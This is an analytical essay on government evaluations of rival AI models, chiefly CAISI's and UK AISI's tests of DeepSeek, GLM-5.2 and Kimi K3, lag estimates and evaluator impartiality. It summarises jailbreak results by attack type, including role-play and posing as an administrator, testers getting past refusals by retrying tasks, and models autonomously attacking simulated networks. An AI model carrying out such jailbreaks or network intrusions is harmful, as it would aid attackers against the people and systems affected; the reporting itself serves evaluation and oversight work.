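One remedy is for a third party to hold the tasks and run the test too, as the ARC Prize Foundation already does with ARC-AGI-2. A commenter on the LessWrong post compared the foundation's scores with CAISI's. CAISI scored the two American models about six points lower than the foundation did (63% against about 69% for Opus 4.6, and 79% against 85% for GPT-5.5), which is some evidence that it did not inflate their scores. The commenter had no official score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the comparison does not show whether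 CAISI's conditions lowered the Chinese model's score by more.

CAISI could also release each test after it has finished using it. With each assessment, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the test files that would change if even one character did. Anyone could later recompute the hash from the released files to check that they were the ones CAISI used. However, CAISI would need a new test each time, and could not run it on older closed models that their developers had withdrawn.

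Publishing the biology questions would be a poor solution because they could help people looking for dangerous information. A trusted third party could instead inspect them and check whether CAISI had graded the answers consistently. American readers might trust a university or UK AISI to do this, but Z.ai would probably want a say in the choice.

### Independent estimates of the lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. CAISI had just put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Much of the difference comes from how the two organizations measure the lag.

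Suppose a closed model comes out in August and a better one in November, and an open model matches the August one the following April. CAISI counts from the release of the August model, so it would report a lag of eight months. Epoch counts from the last day on which the best closed model was no better than the open one, which falls in November, so it would report five months.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, is close to this example. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

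Epoch also decided close cases in favor of open models. It recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it did better in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score. Epoch warned that even six months could be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

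Other estimates differ for similar reasons. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the release of the first closed model to score at least as high on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. It matches GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI had matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2 and reported a lag of six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models, covered only hacking. The institute gave models 70 of its own short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.5, released five months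 earlier.

The institute also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On one called "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The figure of "4 to 7 months" therefore covers two kinds of test and is not a margin of error. It doesn't cover V4 Pro's result on "The Last Ones", which was worse than Sonnet 4.5's. V4 Pro's lag there was more than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it was new. UK AISI considered the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them.

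| Estimate | What it compares | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, averaged over January to May | General index | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models | Its own hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with US models | Nine benchmarks, two held out | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models | Nine benchmarks, one held out | 6 months; 4 on hacking |
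| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 with closed models | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |

The best outside support for CAISI's results is that UK AISI, using different tasks, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking. The British study also supports CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

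Several of the other estimates are not fully independent. The LessWrong team took almost all its data from Epoch's collection of benchmark results, so its figures and Epoch's are partly two analyses of the same data. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months "according to external data", so the institute did not measure the gap itself.

If CAISI were exaggerating the American lead, it should estimate longer lags than others do. It usually does for general ability, though the counting rules and held-out tests could explain that. In the latest comparison of hacking ability, CAISI's estimate was the shorter one. It put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in September 2026, and a month later Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate of six to seven months.

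### Outside evidence on DeepSeek's safeguards

Outsiders have done less to check CAISI's findings on misuse. UK AISI found that V4 Pro occasionally refused its hacking tasks, mostly ones involving reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Its testers got past the refusals by repeating the task a few times. That fits CAISI's view that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak, but many of these tasks resemble ordinary security work, and a model that helps with them might not help an openly malicious user.

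The jailbreaks in ForesightSafety Bench worked far better on one newer DeepSeek model than on another, so a result for one model may not hold for the next. Neither group tested R1-0528 with CAISI's requests, so neither has confirmed the 94% figure that CAISI reported for that model in 2025. Outsiders could still check that figure, because R1-0528's weights are public and will not change.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

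In their joint assessment of 23 July 2026, which they called preliminary, UK AISI and CAISI reported results from two tests of Kimi K3.

ExploitBench tests attacks on the Chrome browser's V8 software. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome on this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

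The other test was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network from the British study. It has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that later steps take more work because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 had therefore done less than half of the work by step 17.

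Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But that one success shows that the model can break into a small, poorly defended network by itself once someone has given it initial access.

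The institutes disclosed other limits. The simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off security alerts. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards off. Kimi K3's overall hacking score, based on ExploitBench alone, had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the leading American models. Those models averaged 76.2%, while CAISI's highest ExploitBench score two weeks earlier was 57.2%, for Mythos Preview. This suggests that the unnamed group included newer and stronger models, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without knowing which ones.

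The institutes reported one set of results without saying which of them ran each test, so it is also unclear how much of the testing was joint. GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps matches where it stalled in UK AISI's own study, so that result may have come from the earlier British runs. If each institute ran one of the two tests, neither repeated the other's measurements.

Outsiders can now do some of the checking themselves because Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the equipment needed to host it costs millions to tens of millions of yen, according to UDN's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*, a Taiwanese news report. The report also describes a test by a Nikkei publication and the American company Weights & Biases, in which Kimi K3 ranked sixth overall but 33rd for ethics and 70th for controlling inappropriate content. The test did not involve hacking,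 but its results support the institutes' finding that Kimi K3's safeguards were weak.

### Two scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint assessment. If every task has all 16 flags, there are 656 flags in total, and the two scores differ by about 20 flags.

The difference between the two scores could be due to chance, but that is not very likely. CAISI gave a standard error of 0.9 points for its own score. If the other score had the same standard error, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points. The actual difference is 2.4 times that, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about 2% of the time.

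A change in the set-up is more likely. For its own report, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, allowed 300 messages per task and turned on an option called AutoNudge. The joint assessment does not include these details. The institutes may have used the official version of the test, a different message limit or another copy of the model, and any of these could change the score by a few points. They did not explain the difference.

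The difference matters mainly to anyone trying to repeat the test, who could get 24% and wonder whether CAISI's 21.4% was wrong. NIST also updated the joint assessment on 12 August without saying what had changed, which leaves readers to compare its scores with earlier reports. The headline scores match those in The Decoder's July article, so the update probably did not affect them.

### How politicians used the assessment

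According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick publicly cited the joint assessment, and David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, backed him. Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American models were still ahead, and that President Trump's light regulation was working.

Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that a week earlier Sacks had called Kimi K3 "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the race with China. He used that to argue against regulation, and he still argued against it after the assessment changed his view of the race.

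Sacks also went beyond the institutes' tests, which covered only hacking. Kimi K3 did much better on general ability. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Sacks and Fedasiuk could both be right about the tests they had in mind.

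Others linked the scores to the accusation that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggested that this would explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, because Anthropic's filters block answers about hacking and Moonshot could not have copied them. But the same scores would result if Moonshot had not trained Kimi K3 for hacking. Moonshot denies the accusation, and the institutes' tests could not settle whether it is true.

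In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that CAISI's findings on how Chinese models manipulate content were "no longer being published" (Khanna, 2026). His letter also cited the joint assessment of Kimi K3's safeguards. Outsiders can rerun a test to check a score that CAISI releases, but they cannot tell whether it ran other tests and withheld the results.

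### Whether an ally counts as independent

UK AISI is part of the British government, so neither Lutnick nor his department can order it to change a result. It has its own tests, and in the same month it published a study showing that open-weight models had narrowed the gap, an inconvenient finding for Washington. Its participation gives American and British readers reason to think that a gross error or a politically altered score is less likely.

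Chinese officials have less reason to be reassured. Britain is a close military and intelligence ally of the United States, and both institutes depend on American companies for access to models with the safeguards off. China had no say in choosing the tests, reference models or partner. The timing would not have helped either. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as arguing that week over whose models other countries should use. Xi Jinping had just promised cooperation with developing countries through a new Chinese-backed AI organisation.

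American officials were also threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions over the alleged copying. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and promised to retaliate against any action that seriously harmed Chinese interests, according to The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3*. The ministry was responding to the accusations and threats, not to the test scores, but Beijing would probably see a report by the same government and its ally as connected to the same dispute.

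Moonshot can check Kimi K3's score by running ExploitBench on the model and comparing the result with the published 32%. It cannot check the American models' 76.2%, because those models are unnamed and their developers control access to the versions without safeguards. Chinese experts therefore have to trust the two institutes about how far behind Kimi K3 was. Beijing would probably find an evaluator from a country outside the rivalry more credible on this than a second ally.

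## Assessments of foreign models by other governments

Like Britain, most of the governments that have published findings on Chinese AI are involved in the rivalry. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, South Korea is an American ally, and the Czech Republic and Estonia belong to NATO. Chinese state bodies have in turn published warnings about American AI products.

Governments outside the United States also warn people about rivals' AI. South Korea's intelligence service issued such a warning more than seven months before CAISI reported on DeepSeek. But few bodies have published a method that others could repeat, and few have judged products from their own country by the same standard.

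### Tests that covered only Chinese products

On 16 November 2025, Taiwan's top intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, published findings on the Chinese AI apps DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao, according to Focus Taiwan (2025). The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the bureau acted under Taiwan's National Intelligence Services Act and worked with two criminal investigation agencies.

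The bureau checked the apps against 15 indicators from a mobile security standard issued by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tongyi violated 11 of them, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. DeepSeek, which had the fewest violations, was the only one of the five that Taiwan had already banned from government devices.

The bureau reported no results for apps from other countries. Common violations included requesting location data and collecting device details, which many apps do. DeepSeek's eight violations would mean much less if ChatGPT had seven than if it had one. The standard is general, so someone else could apply it to ChatGPT and compare the results.

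The bureau assessed the models' answers using ten indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center. As in NewsGuard's audit, some of the answers it objected to were plainly false, such as that China's central government currently governs Taiwan, while others, such as "Taiwan is not a country", were disputed. The bureau also found that the models could easily produce inflammatory or defamatory content, but without results for American models, it is unclear whether this problem is specific to Chinese models.

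The bureau urged the public not to download Chinese apps. On 17 November the Taipei Times reported that the public sector had banned DeepSeek but not the other four apps. Three days later a deputy minister said that Taiwan prohibited Chinese-developed AI apps in all government agencies (Taipei Times, 2025). The deputy minister may have been referring to a rule, in place since 2019, that restricts products that endanger Taiwan's cybersecurity. The Ministry of Digital Affairs had already classified DeepSeek as such a product.

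A second Taiwanese body, the National Institute of Cyber Security, ran a test much closer to CAISI's. Its *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告* describes how the institute tried 500 of its own jailbreaks on a downloaded DeepSeek model.

| Type of jailbreak | Share of attempts the model resisted |
|---|---|
| Getting the model to continue a text | 20–32% |
| Asking the model to play a role | 50–58% |
| Asking the model to run or interpret code | 40–50% |
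| Posing as an administrator or regulator | 50–82% |

At least 68% of one type of jailbreak attempt succeeded against the model, and as few as 18% of another type did. This supports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, though the success rate varies with the type of jailbreak.

The institute published only a few sample questions and no results for another model. It contrasted DeepSeek with Meta, which offers a downloadable filter called Llama Guard. But Llama Guard is a separate program that a company could also use with DeepSeek's model. The institute advised against using DeepSeek for any application, partly for reasons it had not tested, such as the chance that prices would rise.

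The Czech national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, issued its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) under the Cyber Security Act, which provides for such warnings when the agency learns of a threat. NÚKIB rated the threat "High", and organisations that run critical systems must use that rating in their own risk assessments. The warning does not ban anything, but the government adopted a resolution with instructions to ministries on the same day, according to NÚKIB (2025).

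NÚKIB's reasons included Chinese law, which obliges companies to support intelligence work, and a technical analysis of DeepSeek's mobile app. The analysis found that the app sent some data unencrypted, used an outdated encryption method and had encryption keys written into its code. Security researchers can check these claims because NÚKIB named the flaws, but they cannot check the classified information it received from its partners.

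NÚKIB also said that ten countries and territories had already acted against DeepSeek, and treated this as a sign that the concerns about it were objective. However, government bodies often rely on each other. NÚKIB's list includes South Korea and Taiwan, and Taiwan's National Security Bureau reviewed foreign security reports and cited other countries' warnings and bans. The ten restrictions are much weaker evidence than independent tests would be if several governments acted on the same few findings.

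NÚKIB's warning exempts DeepSeek's open models when an organisation runs them locally and they cannot contact the company's servers. CAISI tested these models, so the two bodies examined almost entirely different things and neither confirms the other's findings. The warning would not cover a Czech ministry that ran V3.1 on its own machines, but an attacker could still hijack any email agent the ministry built on the model.

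### Findings without a published method

On 9 February 2025 South Korea's National Intelligence Service announced the results of a "technical verification" of DeepSeek, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIS*. The service, which also oversees cybersecurity operations (Kim, 2025, *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks*), found that DeepSeek collected too much personal information, trained on everything users typed, and shared user data with advertisers without restriction.

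In its one explicit comparison, South Korea's spy agency said that DeepSeek, "unlike other generative AI services", collected keyboard input patterns, which can identify a person by how they type. Reuters' *SoKor spy agency* (2025) quotes the claim but does not name the other services. NÚKIB later noted that DeepSeek's December 2024 privacy policy disclosed this collection and that DeepSeek removed the passage in February 2025. The Korean finding could therefore have come from reading the policy instead of examining the app.

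The Korea Times (2025) reported that the service had also asked DeepSeek where kimchi comes from. DeepSeek answered Korea when asked in Korean and China when asked in Chinese. This example alone could be an accident, but CAISI found a similar effect of language with 190 questions.

The intelligence service sent government agencies a notice urging them to take precautions. South Korea blocked DeepSeek on government devices on 6 February (Fortune, 2025), three days before the service published its findings. The notice may have influenced that decision, but the published findings came too late to do so.

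Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service released its annual report on 10 February 2026, according to The Baltic Times' *Russia does not plan to attack NATO this year* (2026). One chapter, *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, describes DeepSeek's answers about Estonia's history and security. DeepSeek was fairly neutral about events in 1991 and 2007 but evasive about recent ones.

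In 2023, the Chinese ambassador to France claimed that former Soviet republics have no effective status under international law. DeepSeek usually declined to discuss the remark, while "Western AI systems" summarised it in detail. When the service asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine without mentioning China, about 80% of DeepSeek's answer was China's official position.

The service quoted several answers at length, and anyone can put the same questions to DeepSeek. But it did not name the Western systems or publish a full list of questions or a count of answers, so readers cannot tell whether the examples are typical.

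Some of the service's conclusions go beyond its evidence. It treated DeepSeek's use of "we" and "our" for China as proof that the model was copying text from official statements. A model trained on many such statements could write that way without copying any of them. The service also warned that every question put to DeepSeek helps train Chinese AI, which is not true of a copy run offline. The service announced no ban or other legal measure.

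The Swedish study *Guided Intelligence* is a borderline case. The Psychological Defence Agency paid for it, but its four authors are responsible for the conclusions, so it is better described as government-funded research than as an assessment by the Swedish state. The study tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none "completely free of Chinese information guidance", according to CEPA.

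### South Korea's privacy regulator

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) investigated whether DeepSeek had broken the country's data protection law, but did not try to judge the model's capabilities or political bias. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, investigators found the app silently contacting servers of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported that DeepSeek also gave the commission documents about its data transfers abroad.

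The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data overseas without their consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience. The commission replied that this did not require sending prompts, and confirmed that DeepSeek had blocked the transfers from 10 April, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

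Radio Free Asia also reports the commission's estimate that the transfers may have affected around 1.5 million users. The app had about 50,000 daily users and was available for a month. Multiplying 50,000 by 30 days gives 1.5 million, but this counts a person who used the app every day as 30 users. If the commission calculated the figure this way, the number of people affected was probably much smaller.

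DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and voluntarily suspended new downloads, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*. At the end of April it revised its privacy policy and published a Korean version. The app then returned to Korean app stores, although DeepSeek had accepted only part of what the commission recommended, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

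The PIPC also enforces the law against Korean companies, which makes it harder to dismiss the DeepSeek case as hostility to China. Its list of notices includes sanctions against the telecoms company SKT over a data breach in 2025. IAPP describes a case against the Korean payment company Kakao Pay, in which the commission declared a transfer of data to China illegal and used that violation to justify deleting an AI model.

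### Chinese findings on American products

In July 2026 the National Vulnerability Database of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It said versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 contained a monitoring mechanism that could send a user's location and identity markers to remote servers without consent, according to ABC Color's *China advierte de riesgos de seguridad en Claude Code* (2026). The database called this a backdoor and advised users to remove those versions or install a safe one.

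The core facts in the warning seem to be right. A week earlier, Claude Code engineer Thariq Shihipar had written that Anthropic started an "experiment" in March to catch unauthorised resellers and people copying its models, and that the company was about to remove it, according to Mint's *AI trade war heats up*. The word "backdoor" is more doubtful, because it usually suggests a way for an outsider to get in or take control, while both accounts describe a mechanism that collected information.

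The database named the affected versions, so anyone with an old copy can examine it. But the notice covered only Claude Code, and there is no sign that the database ran the same check on Chinese programming tools. Like NÚKIB's analysis of DeepSeek's app, the notice concerned the software around a model. It did not cover Claude's abilities or answers. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) discusses the notice alongside an investigation by US House committees into American companies that use Chinese models.

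China's Ministry of State Security has published warnings with less evidence. In June 2026 it cautioned developers about grey-market relay services, which give people in China access to foreign models, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). That warning was mainly about the intermediaries. In September the minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he cited the models' capabilities but reported no test and did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

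Chinese agencies have also warned about AI software that Chinese companies use. In March 2026 the national cyber-emergency team warned that an AI agent called OpenClaw had weak default settings. Tencent had just built a product with OpenClaw, according to The News International's *China’s cyber agency raises concerns over OpenClaw AI*. The team told users how to run the agent more safely, for example by isolating it from other software and turning off automatic updates.

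The closest Chinese counterpart to CAISI's evaluations came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication. Under the lab's thresholds, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger protections and controlled release, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or released further. The lab reported that all recent frontier models were in the green or yellow zones.

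That verdict uses the same thresholds for every model, whatever its country, and the lab's summary does not rank China against the United States. This is more even-handed than Lutnick's presentation of the DeepSeek results. But the verdict was also convenient for Chinese developers, because a red rating would have meant calling on them to stop.

### CAISI among the others

The table sorts the main cases by whether the body published its method and whether it applied the same measure to its own country's products. Estonia and the Czech Republic have no leading AI developers, so for them the fairer question is whether they tested the American products their citizens might use instead.

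| Body | Published method | Same measure for other products | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's intelligence service | None found | Asserted, without details | Notice to agencies |
| China's Ministry of State Security, on Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | None; no test reported | No | None |
| Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service | Sample questions and answers | Unnamed Western systems | Public warning |
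| Taiwan's National Security Bureau | Indicators and app scores | No | Public warning |
| Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security | Types of attack and results | No | Advice not to use DeepSeek |
| NÚKIB | Legal reasons and named flaws | No | Mandatory risk rating |
| China's National Vulnerability Database | Affected versions | No | Advice to remove or update |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | Legal findings | Yes, the same law | Changes by DeepSeek |
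| Shanghai AI Lab | Thresholds and risk areas | Yes, the same thresholds | None |
| CAISI | Detailed, but some tests private | Yes, except on political narratives | None directly |

CAISI does well on both questions, with the main exception of its political test. It published token budgets, settings and margins of error, far more detail than any of the intelligence services gave, and it ran American models on the same ability tests.

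Governments still rarely publish comparisons of rival models' abilities. UK AISI has done so, and Japan's AI Safety Institute compared GLM-5.3 with its predecessor. The other governments in the table mostly asked whether a product was safe to use, which did not require knowing which country was ahead.

### How the issuing body affects the findings

An intelligence service has a strong reason to warn even when it is unsure, because missing a real threat may harm its own country, while a false alarm mainly drives some customers away from a foreign company. It may also know more than it can publish. For both reasons, its warnings are useful to its own government but hard for anyone else to assess. The Estonian and South Korean findings may well be correct, but readers have to rely on the examples the services chose.

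A data protection regulator applies the same rule to every company in the market. It can ask for documents, hear the company's reply and order a remedy. DeepSeek cooperated with the Korean commission, although it did not accept all of the recommendations. It had a reason to cooperate because it wanted to offer its app in South Korea. The commission has no such leverage over a developer that only publishes weights for others to download.

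A standards agency such as NIST measures models and usually leaves others to decide what to do about the results. The results can therefore favour the rival, as CAISI's did on the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI also does not need the developer's cooperation, so Z.ai and DeepSeek had no formal chance to answer its findings before publication, although DeepSeek did have such a chance in Seoul.

These differences also affect whether a company can improve its result. DeepSeek could satisfy much of the Korean commission's complaint by changing its privacy policy, and Anthropic could answer the Chinese warning by removing code. A developer can train its next model to resist hijacking and score better with CAISI. DeepSeek can address only part of NÚKIB's case, since it can fix its app's encryption but cannot exempt itself from Chinese intelligence law. Courts and agencies elsewhere can also order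 companies to hand over data, though NÚKIB stresses that China's espionage rules allow no independent judicial review.

The type of body that publishes an assessment is an imperfect guide to how far to trust it, because technical agencies often work with intelligence services. NÚKIB points out that Chinese companies must report security flaws within two days to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which passes them to the Ministry of State Security. The industry ministry also runs the database that carried the warning about Claude Code. CAISI has a duty to develop tests with the US Intelligence Community. If Americans distrust the Chinese database because of its ministry's links to state security, Chinese readers will probably distrust CAISI for the same reason.

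## Whether publishing rival assessments disqualifies an evaluator as a verifier

Chinese readers have an obvious reason to distrust CAISI, but people also distrust fair evaluators. Whether CAISI could check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China depends on what impartiality requires, which laboratories and inspection bodies have had to define for their own work.

### Three senses of impartiality

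The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), defines impartiality as "presence of objectivity". Under this definition, a laboratory with a conflict of interest can still be impartial if it keeps the conflict from affecting its later work. The standard adapts the definition from one for certification bodies, but deletes "independence" from the list of related terms. CAISI's parent agency has adopted this wording for forensic science in the OSAC Lexicon's entry *Impartiality*.

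The March 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, requires every body to be impartial but sets two grades of independence, type A and type non-A (CITA, *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced*, 2026). NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation authority, lists the requirements for each type. A type A body must be independent of the parties involved and may not design, make, supply, buy or use the items it inspects or "similar competitive items". A non-A body must keep inspection adequately separate from its other activities.

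The parties to an agreement between the United States and China would be the two governments. CAISI and a Chinese state laboratory each belong to one of them, so neither could be a type A body, though either could qualify as a non-A body. The standards cover ordinary inspection and apply to a treaty only by analogy, but they suggest that belonging to one side does not automatically disqualify an inspector.

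An evaluator of rival models can be impartial in three senses. Its mandate is impartial if its duties give it no stake in which country's models do better. Its method is impartial if it would have tested the models and reported the results in the same way had the models' countries of origin been swapped. It is perceived as impartial if the country whose models it assesses believes that the results do not depend on where the models come from.

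CAISI used a largely impartial method in its report on GLM-5.2. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and printed the company's claims next to its own findings. But CAISI's mandate is partisan, because it includes a duty to help ensure American dominance of international standards.

In estimating the capability lag, Epoch AI decided close cases in favour of open models, the strongest of which are Chinese, although no government had told it to favour either country. Epoch disclosed this rule and also gave the lag without it, so readers could correct for it.

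A rival government's perception of an evaluator can be independent of the evaluator's mandate and methods. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations" and said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*. She may have been right about the accusations, but a more careful report would not have changed her mind if she had not read it.

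### The argument for disqualification

The case against CAISI as a verifier has four premises:

1. CAISI's mandate commits it to the American side.
2. Its publications show that it acts on this commitment.
3. A verifier works only if the country it assesses accepts it.
4. Reputations last, so a later change of mandate would not restore trust.

If all four premises are true, and China would reject an evaluator it considers partisan, CAISI cannot become a verifier that China accepts. Without the premise about reputations, the argument would disqualify CAISI today but not after a reform.

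### Whether the mandate could change

Judging by its wording, the mandate is almost certainly partisan. NIST still lists assessing "adversary SI systems" and defending US interests abroad among the centre's duties. The best objection is that a mandate is easy to rewrite. Lutnick turned a safety institute into CAISI with an announcement in June 2025, and a later Commerce Secretary could remove the references to adversaries and dominance in the same way. The department could also create a separate verification unit, just as a non-A inspection body separates inspection from its other work.

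However, if one Commerce Secretary can rewrite the mandate, the next can restore it. China would want assurance that the new duties would last as long as the agreement. A separate unit would still answer to the Secretary, and ISO/IEC lists governance and management among the relationships that can threaten a laboratory's impartiality.

Events in 2026 suggest that this threat is real. In his August letter to Lutnick, Khanna wrote that CAISI's new leader, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lost the post after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. The letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him. Khanna also cited press reports that CAISI was "blocked from publishing model assessment reports". He belongs to the opposition and was asking for an explanation, so his letter does not establish what happened. But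 if the press reports are correct, officials outside CAISI control some of what it publishes.

A change of the party in power might not make the mandate neutral either. Khanna, a Democrat, did not object to CAISI singling out Chinese models. He called China "our main strategic competitor" and complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda. Politicians from both parties want CAISI to do work that makes it look biased to Beijing, so although the mandate could change, there is little sign that it will.

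### Whether the publications are partisan

The best evidence that CAISI acts on its mandate comes from 2025, when its press release on DeepSeek prominently featured Lutnick's claim that American AI "dominates" and its political test covered only Chinese claims. ISO/IEC lists marketing as a possible threat to impartiality. Lutnick's statement was close to marketing because he used test results to recommend American products over foreign ones.

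Later publications are more restrained. CAISI's pages on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro both open with what it tested and how the model compared with others. CAISI has also published several findings that favoured Chinese models, including V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Its defenders can argue that a partisan institute would have left these findings out.

A sceptic in Beijing could reply that a partisan institute would make a few concessions to seem fair. The weight those concessions deserve depends on how often such an institute would make them when they were true, compared with when they were false.

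### A worked example of credibility

Suppose a reader has no idea whether a rival's model is better or worse than an American one, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. A report should change the reader's mind according to Bayes' rule:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if it is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false).

The percentages below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of CAISI's accuracy.

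| Report | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Belief that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral evaluator: "the rival is worse" | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Partisan evaluator: "the rival is worse" | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Partisan evaluator: "the rival is better" | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |

When the partisan evaluator calls the rival worse, a reader's belief that the rival is worse rises only from 50% to about 61%, because the evaluator makes that claim so readily. When it calls the rival better, belief that the rival is better rises to about 89%, almost as high as after a neutral evaluator's report. About five independent reports of "worse" from partisan evaluators would match one from a neutral evaluator. Five reports from the same institute would not be enough, because the same bias could affect all of them.

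The finding that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2 fits the last row well. Outsiders cannot rerun the test because the benchmark is private. But the result weakens Lutnick's case against foreign AI, so CAISI had little reason to invent it, which makes it more credible. The finding that V4 Pro costs less is more credible for the same reason.

This argument applies less well to the finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model. A government that wants to restrict Chinese models can cite their strength, especially at hacking, as a reason to do so. If this led the partisan evaluator to falsely praise the rival in 25% of cases rather than 5%, its praise would raise belief only to about 62%. A finding in a rival's favour is therefore persuasive only if it goes against the evaluator's interests.

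The result also depends on the 60% chance that the partisan evaluator calls the rival worse when it isn't. Publishing a false score is riskier when anyone can download the model and rerun the test. If this risk reduced the 60% to 20%, a report that the rival was worse would raise belief in that claim to about 83%. Beijing therefore has more reason to believe CAISI's results on public benchmarks than its unfavourable results on private ones.

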